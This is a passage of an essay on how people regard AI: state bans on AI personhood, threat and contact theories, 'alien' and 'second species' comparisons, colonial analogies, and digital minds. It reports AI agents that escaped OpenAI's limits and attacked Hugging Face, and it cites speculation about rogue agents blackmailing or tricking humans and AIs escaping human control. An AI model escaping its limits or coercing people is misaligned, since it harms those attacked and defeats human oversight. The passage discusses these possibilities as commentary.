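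Supporters' main practical argument is that if a program could be a legal person, a company might try to shift the blame for harm onto it. Maynard said his bill would stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would make a system's owner or user responsible for harm, and manufacturers liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not be an excuse.

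Some sponsors also argue from human nature. When someone asked Ohio's sponsor, Thad Claggett, how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his image. Maynard appealed to the Declaration of Independence's account of where rights come from (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026)). Their view resembles that of the New York judges who denied Happy the elephant her freedom because she was not human, and no discovery about a machine's abilities could count against it.

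Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, accepts that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects that legislatures are treating an unsettled scientific question as closed, in laws with no expiry date and no procedure for considering new evidence. He proposes a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if the National Academies find that the science has changed. A later legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost overstates their effect when he says they close the question "permanently". But legislatures seldom revisit old laws without a reason, and officials may stop asking a question that the law has settled.

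Most of the dispute would disappear if legislators treated personhood and sentience separately. The two don't always go together, since companies are legal persons that feel nothing and cats can feel pain but are not legal persons. Ohio could make owners liable without declaring AI nonsentient, and Tennessee has excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" without ruling on whether AI is sentient. The bans change little for now. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* cites a survey of more than 500 American law professors in which just over 6% thought that any AI already counted as a legal person. The paper also reports another survey, in which just over a third of respondents saw a reasonable legal basis for letting a sentient AI bring a case.

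These laws could still matter later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the elephant and chimpanzee cases, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that the legislature is taking a decision that belongs to judges. The case was pending in June 2026. Oklahoma's bill was still awaiting a vote in April, according to LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard may bring back some of his ideas. In Ohio, TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, testified against the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI testified for it (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

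### Two kinds of threat

A theory from social psychology about why people turn against other groups may help explain the AIMS results. Walter and Cookie Stephan distinguished realistic threats, which are dangers to a group's safety, jobs or power, from symbolic threats to its values and way of life. Researchers who study robots have adapted the second idea by asking whether a machine threatens human distinctiveness, the sense that humans have something no other being has.

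In 2016 Francesca Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed people pictures of machine-like robots, robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that could pass for people. Participants saw the androids as the greatest threat to human identity. The same year, Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that a very humanlike robot seemed more threatening than a less humanlike one to people who had heard that robots could outperform humans. In 2017 Jakub Złotowski and two colleagues reported that people who watched videos of robots acting on their own saw robots as a greater threat, both to human identity and to human safety and resources, than people who watched robots under human control. The first group was also more opposed to robotics research.

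In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) had people read about advances in AI and then rate how essential various traits are to being human. Compared with people who had not read about AI, these readers gave more weight to traits that machines seem to lack. Edward Tyson reacted in much the same way in 1699, after seeing how closely a chimpanzee's brain resembled a human's.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, reports that 70% of Americans said in March 2026 that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, and 73% were concerned in September that it might threaten human survival. Rainie and Anderson made people choose between two statements, even if they expected neither outcome. The statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing us in most tasks was chosen by 64%, and the other 36% chose the statement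 that it will free people to find greater purpose.

People feel calmer about AI when they think about themselves, just as Americans expected to react better to aliens than everyone else would. Among the 1,163 chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 45% said they often or always felt curious when they thought about AI, 9% felt threatened and 7% felt obsolete. Yet 56% of users thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. Most people evidently aren't upset that AI outperforms them, perhaps because it helps them with tasks such as writing emails.

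The two threats call for different remedies. A government could ease fears about jobs or safety with measures such as income guarantees or strict testing, but these wouldn't reassure someone who objects to a machine because it writes poems. The polls show that many people have both worries, but they don't show which one makes people want a ban.

### Does contact make people friendlier?

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when their members meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the authorities' support. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp tested this contact hypothesis in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), which combined 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation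 was about −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for only about 4% of the differences in prejudice. The correlation was stronger, at about −0.29, where the contact met Allport's conditions, but more contact was usually associated with less prejudice even without them.

Tolerant people are also more likely to seek out contact with other groups. To avoid this bias, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues (2019) looked for studies that had assigned people to contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day later. They found only 27. Most reported that contact reduced prejudice, though the effect was smaller for racial and ethnic prejudice than, for example, for prejudice against disabled people.

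Some small studies suggest that contact with machines improves people's attitudes towards them. Rebecca Stafford and colleagues found in 2010 that people at a New Zealand retirement home had better attitudes towards robots after spending half an hour with one. A 2019 analysis by Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh who had come across self-driving cars on the street expected more safety benefits from them than people who had not. The first study had no comparison group, and in the second, the people who had come across the cars may have differed from the others in other ways.

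The evidence conflicts on how contact with chatbots relates to people's attitudes toward AI. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more conscious experience to it, and in the 2024 AIMS survey, people who read or watched more about AI showed more moral concern for it. But the Prolific users showed less moral concern than the national sample, despite having much more experience with AI, and Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap with any characteristic they measured. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of them expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Between 2021 and 2026, as contact with AI rose enormously, Americans became more afraid of it and less concerned for its welfare.

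These results do not refute the contact hypothesis, because other things changed too. Young people may be gloomier because AI threatens the jobs they hope to get. News about layoffs, fake videos and warnings from AI companies' executives also reached people who had never used a chatbot. A fair test would randomly assign people to months of contact with AI, then measure fear, belief that AI has a mind, and moral concern separately, since one can rise while another falls.

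Contact with a chatbot also fails Allport's first condition, equal status. The user gives orders and the program carries them out, and either the user or the company can end the relationship at any time. Spanish settlers had daily contact with the people who worked for them under the encomienda, but this rarely led the settlers to think they should give up the labour.

### Could machines bring humans together?

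In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray used six studies with a total of 3,312 participants to test whether thinking about robots changes how people see one another. People who just read about the spread of robot workers expressed less prejudice towards other races and religions, and were more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, they divided wages more equally between their own group and others. Jackson and his colleagues attributed this to "panhumanism", a stronger sense that all humans belong to one group.

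The effect appeared within minutes of reading a text, among participants who had not lost jobs to robots. Evidence from people who fear losing their jobs to automation, or who live where others have, is less encouraging. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz (2020) found in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* that people who worried more about automation were more hostile to immigrants. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied elections in 13 western European countries and found that workers more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. A shared rival may unite people who feel secure, but people competing for the remaining jobs may blame human competitors, such as immigrants, and vote against them.

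Humanlike machines could also lower people's opinion of other humans. In *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2024), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that people who saw machines as having social and emotional abilities came to see humans as more like machines and became more willing to accept the mistreatment of employees. Jackson and his colleagues had people think of robots as a separate group of workers, which may have made the distinction between humans and machines clearer, whereas Kim and McGill's participants thought about machines that seemed to have feelings, which blurs that distinction.

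## Whether AI systems resemble new species, and what changes if there are many kinds

Most people who use chatbots treat them as products, but some of the people who build AI compare it to a new species or to visitors from another planet. Much of the history of conquests and first contacts is a guide to how people might react to AI only if that comparison is right.

### The second species argument

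The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with what he considers the most succinct argument for worrying about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. His "second species" argument has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He sometimes makes the same point by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

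Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic". The premise is about power, and a powerful neighbour is dangerous only if it is careless or wants something that would harm you. In a footnote he adds part of the missing step, which is that if superintelligent AIs pursued goals that conflicted with human interests, we could not stop them. A complete argument would also need a reason to expect such goals. Some people compare the AIs to aliens on their way to Earth, but Carlsmith points out that "we get to build the aliens in question".

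Carlsmith also regrets that the argument presents a new kind of mind mainly as a threat, which leaves out wonder and gentleness. He describes a documentary about a filmmaker who visited a wild octopus every day until she reached out and touched his hand. He remembers that when he first used GPT-3, an early language model, he wanted to ask it, gently, what it was. But he tells the story of Timothy Treadwell too, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes have to see the same being as both an enemy and a fellow creature.

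### The alien comparison in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* in October that "we're creating alien beings" and that we have only a couple of years to adapt. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said that this figure had no basis in science and all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang makes his money from AI, so he is hardly a neutral critic, but he is right that Hinton's number is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

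In September, OpenAI's chief scientist explained the comparison more fully in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, producing a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully explain. Because human minds came from a very different process, he thinks nobody can assume that AI will follow human principles by default.

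Pachocki hopes that developers will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. This is more persuasive coming from him than from an outsider, because a slowdown could cost his company money. He also says that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI, but his company could benefit from that argument.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought both companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told ABC News that developing superintelligence was comparable to calling an alien civilisation to Earth, according to a Russian news report, *Бывший исследователь Anthropic Коксон сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца* (Куницына,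 2026). People who oppose sending messages to other stars similarly complain that a few people are making a decision whose consequences everyone will have to live with.

### Where the comparison with a species fails

AI systems lack the distinctive bodies and long separate descent of a species. Their lineages of earlier versions go back only a few years, and they can mix, because companies can train a new model on the output of a rival's model.

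AI systems are also unusual newcomers because their hosts make them. The Mexica had no influence over what Cortés wanted, whereas developers choose what an AI learns from and what behaviour they reward. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, objects that people control the data, the objective and the switch that stops training. It argues that people may be able to control a system even if they can't explain it. It also treats the fear of creations that turn on their makers as a Western storytelling habit, and contrasts it with the ancient Chinese tale of Yan Shi, a craftsman who simply took his lifelike puppet apart.

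The commentary is not neutral, since it urges China to keep up its pace while Americans frighten themselves. But it is right to distinguish explaining something from controlling it. Shepherds bred reliable sheepdogs for centuries without knowing any genetics, though some of the dogs they bred bit people. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the researchers, so control over the training does not guarantee control over the resulting system. An off switch is useful only if people know what to switch off and when. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models.

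Companies also own their AI systems and can rent them out, alter them or delete them, whereas nobody owned Cortés or the Leahys. Captive chimpanzees and enslaved people are closer precedents, and their owners had a financial reason to take little notice of what they wanted. Ownership helps everyone else by identifying someone who can be made to pay for damage, but it also gives the owner a reason to put the system to work before anyone is sure it is safe.

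AI systems also differ from biological species in that they can be copied. A human population that doubled every 25 years would take 33 doublings, or 825 years, to grow from one person to more than eight billion. A program whose copies doubled every day would reach that number in 33 days if there were enough computers to run them. In practice there wouldn't be, so chips and electricity would limit its numbers much as food limits an animal's. A trick that fools one copy of a model will also probably fool the others, whereas the Spaniards in Mexico didn't all make the same mistakes.

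AI systems did not evolve, so they lack some of the usual motives for conquest. Natural selection gave animals hunger, fear and a drive to reproduce, and the colonists who took Native land wanted crops, gold and labour. A language model doesn't need food, but money, computers and electricity would help an AI system pursue almost any long-term goal, and so would staying switched on. It could compete with people for these resources without feeling anything like greed. Evolution also gave humans affection for their children and sympathy for strangers, and a system that never evolved might lack these restraints too.

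AI may be more formidable than any human newcomer because it could outthink its hosts. The Spaniards had better weapons than the Mexica but were no cleverer, and the Mexica soon found ways to fight horsemen and guns. Adapting to a more intelligent newcomer would be much harder. Pachocki points out that an AI could be very useful or very dangerous without exceeding every human ability, as long as it exceeded enough of them. If that happens, Carlsmith's chimpanzees would be a better comparison for humans than the Mexica.

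### Human writing and human motives

One objection to calling AI alien is that language models are trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. They can therefore use human languages from the start and discuss human jokes, laws and religions. Unlike the New Guinea highlanders, ChatGPT's users could ask it what it was, although its answers were not necessarily reliable.

Louis Rosenberg, author of the short 2020 book *Arrival Mind*, answered this objection in a 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. He wrote that "we are training AI systems to know humans, not to be human". A system could understand people well and still harm them. Rosenberg thinks an alien intelligence made on Earth would be more dangerous than one from far away, because it would know our weaknesses from the moment it arrived. Yet people would fear the distant one more, which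 he calls a paradox.

Carlsmith has a related worry that AIs "will be wearing human costumes". Developers train AIs to seem human, and the AIs may have reasons to seem more human than they are. Rosenberg is less convincing when he says that AI will almost certainly put its own interests first, as every intelligent creature we have encountered has done. Those creatures all evolved, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how something that didn't evolve will behave.

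Pachocki explains why good values might not survive training. He describes two main ways of teaching them:

- Developers can reward a model for acting according to written principles. This often works well, but it depends on which situations the training covered and on how the model behaves in new ones.
- They can build on the examples of good behaviour already present in human writing. Later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit whatever it is trying to achieve.

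In the attack on Hugging Face, the AI agents' values carried over only in part. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. People also apply their values only in part, as the Spanish Crown did when it banned the enslavement of Native Americans but kept forced labour.

Human motives would not make AI safe, since people with human motives have conquered other people, as the Spanish did in Mexico. Alien motives would not necessarily make AI dangerous either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AI built with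 anything like current methods would kill everyone. How much an AI resembles a human is therefore a separate question from how safe it is, and calling an AI "alien" tends to confuse the two.

### AI as conqueror and AI as colonised

Writers who compare AI to colonialism disagree about who the colonisers are.

| Reading | Coloniser | Colonised | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquistador | AI | Humans | AI has lasting goals of its own and the power to impose them |
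| Exploited party | Humans | AI | AI has interests that people can harm |
| Data colonialism | Technology companies | People whose data and labour they use | Companies take much more than they give back |

The first reading appears in *Genesis* (2024), by former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Lobo's book chapter on the website E-International Relations, quotes their description of AI arriving on our shores "like the conquistadors, triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust". Lobo adds that humans could be subjugated by something they made out of data from their own minds.

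Lobo warns that some humans might side with AI. He mentions La Malinche, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for Cortés, and Urban, a Hungarian engineer who built cannon for the Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453 after the Byzantine emperor had turned him down. Neither was really a traitor. A defeated Maya town had given Malinche to Cortés as a slave, and she owed the Mexica nothing. Urban was a foreigner selling his skills. Their stories suggest that people who get little from their own side will not feel bound to defend it, which is a reason to expect humans to divide over AI.

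Lobo also sees an important difference from the conquest of the Americas, because humans still have the power to pause AI. He proposes a second Valladolid debate, this time about the risks to ourselves. The first is not an encouraging model, because the Crown licensed new expeditions within a few years. Lobo is wary of Hinton's suggestion that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. Canada and Australia sent Indigenous children to boarding schools supposedly for their own good, and an AI that cared for us might likewise override our wishes.

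Degroot reverses the comparison, casting humans as the imperial power and machines as the labour force. Developers use "alignment" to mean making an AI's goals fit human ones, but Degroot would like it to mean helping machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are, rather than enslaving them. He thinks the parallels with colonialism should change how we treat machines even if they never truly think like people.

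That is partly right, since people who get used to giving orders to a humanlike servant may start treating other humans worse. But a machine can be a victim only if things can go well or badly for it. Degroot notes that researchers can identify patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to particular concepts. This is some evidence that the models represent the world, but little evidence about whether they can suffer.

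The first two readings could both come true, one after the other. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and by 1804 had founded the state of Haiti. Lobo suggests that an AI trying to escape human control might see this as decolonisation. People who fear that AI will act as a conquistador will want to control it more tightly, while people who see it as an exploited worker will want to loosen that control. Either group could do serious harm if it is wrong.

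In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) focus on data extraction and corporate power. Their reading is the easiest of the three to investigate now because it doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Lobo gives the example of poorly paid workers in Kenya and Colombia who process data for AI companies. Describing AI itself as the conqueror can distract from the people who own it.

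### Fifteen relations among six kinds

The second species argument is about one new kind of intelligent being, but there may be several. If there are *n* kinds, including humans, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and humans belong to *n* − 1 of them.

| Kinds, including humans | Pairs | Pairs that include humans | Pairs among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
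| 11 | 55 | 10 | 45 |

With five new kinds, two thirds of the relationships between pairs of kinds would not involve humans. A war or a bargain between two of the new kinds could still decide what happened to us.

Relations between pairs also affect one another. In the 1940s the psychologist Fritz Heider suggested that some patterns among three parties are unstable, such as being friends with two people who hate each other. Cortés was in that position for some months, as the ally of Tlaxcala and the guest of its enemy Moctezuma, and the arrangement ended in war. In Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary's 1956 version of the theory, a trio is balanced if it has either no hostile relations or exactly two. They proved that if every trio in a group is balanced, the group is either friendly throughout or divided into two hostile camps.

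For six kinds, this leaves 2^5, or 32, possible arrangements. One is universal friendship, and the other 31 are different ways of splitting into two camps. Only one of those splits sets humans alone against all five newcomers, as the second species argument brings to mind. The arrangements aren't necessarily equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities. If the newcomers had much more in common with one another than with us, humans standing alone might be the most likely arrangement.

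The European great powers before the First World War are a real example with the same numbers. In 2006 the physicists Tibor Antal, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner traced the alliances of six of them from 1872 to 1907. By 1907, Britain, France and Russia were on one side and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on the other, which made nine of the fifteen relations hostile. The pattern was balanced, but war broke out seven years later. Italy then changed sides, so even a balanced pattern can change.

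### Whose side the new kinds would take

Counting pairs of kinds assumes that each kind acts as one party. Humans have never acted as one party, and AI systems may not either. Two copies of the same model can work for opposing sides in a lawsuit, and models from rival companies can work for the same government. If each of six kinds split into just two factions, there would be 12 parties and 66 pairs. As long as people own AI systems, which side a system is on may depend more on its owner than on its kind.

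Pachocki expects alliances between humans and AIs. He wants well-behaved AI to protect computer systems and fight rogue agents in real time, and he expects some rogue agents to win human help by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". He also says developers now have to train AIs to cope with a variety of other AIs, which means AIs are already dealing with one another. Hinton recalls that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea that rogue agents would learn to talk to each other.

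Rivalry among new kinds could help humans, who might use one against another as the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards against the Mexica. But the Tlaxcalans had an army to offer their allies. *Book review*, a post about *Genesis* on the forum LessWrong, mentions the book's suggestion that people may be targeted less in war because they will no longer affect the result. A group that weak would usually have little to offer as an ally. For now, humans have plenty to offer an AI, since they run the power stations, make the chips and write the laws. Their bargaining position would get worse as machines took over those jobs.

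Humans might become more than one kind. According to The Washington Times (2024), *Genesis* suggests that people may have to consider biological engineering to avoid becoming inferior to machines. Engineered humans could then be a sixth newcomer, or the most useful ally of unengineered humans.

### Rules for unlike minds

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks the categories of animal, machine and human will not be enough to classify new kinds of systems. In 2020 he and his colleagues announced "xenobots", tiny clusters of frog cells that move on their own and resemble no natural animal. Engineers can also combine living cells with electronics and software. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin proposed classifying such systems by experiment, according to what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a clock does, people have to rebuild it,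 but they can adjust a thermostat's setting, train a dog with rewards, and may be able to persuade a person with reasons.

Lawmakers rely mainly on rewards, punishments and reasons, and assume that these work in roughly the same way for everyone. Prison deters people because they have one life and don't want to spend it in a cell. A program might not notice being paused for a year, and a copy saved before a crime would not remember committing it. Losing access to computers might be a better deterrent. Lawmakers could keep the same aim for every kind, such as preventing theft, but would need different ways of achieving it.

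Elections would also be difficult if people shared a society with digital minds (minds that run on computers), a scenario Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have considered. One person, one vote works partly because nobody can produce ten thousand adult voters overnight. Someone could do that by copying a digital mind with voting rights, so a democracy would have to limit copying or change how it counts votes. A state that promised every new citizen an income would have the same problem.

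In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom also described "super-beneficiaries", possible digital minds that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, perhaps because they ran faster or enjoyed things more intensely. If resources were directed to wherever they did the most good, humans might be left with almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom hoped that humans and digital minds could live together on better terms, since even a small share of a much richer economy might be enough for people to live well.

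One way to deal with such differences would be a separate agreement between each pair of kinds, but six kinds would need fifteen agreements, and a seventh would add six more. A single code would be simpler to run but harder to agree on, because every kind would have to accept it. Humans have some experience of both approaches, through bilateral treaties and the law of the sea, but all the parties were human and so ate, slept and died in the same way.

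Experts think digital minds could arrive soon enough for these problems to matter. Lucius Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad surveyed 67 of them in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, defining a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. These figures may be too high, because some of the experts specialise in digital minds and people rarely specialise in something they consider impossible. But AI researchers in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues gave a similar median for 2100.

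Many of the 67 expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. They thought that within ten years of the first one, digital minds might together have as much capacity for well-being and suffering as billions of humans. They also expected many digital minds to say they were conscious and ask for rights, and people to disagree about whether to believe them. Those disagreements could be harder to settle with many kinds of digital minds than with one, because evidence that one kind could feel might not apply to another.
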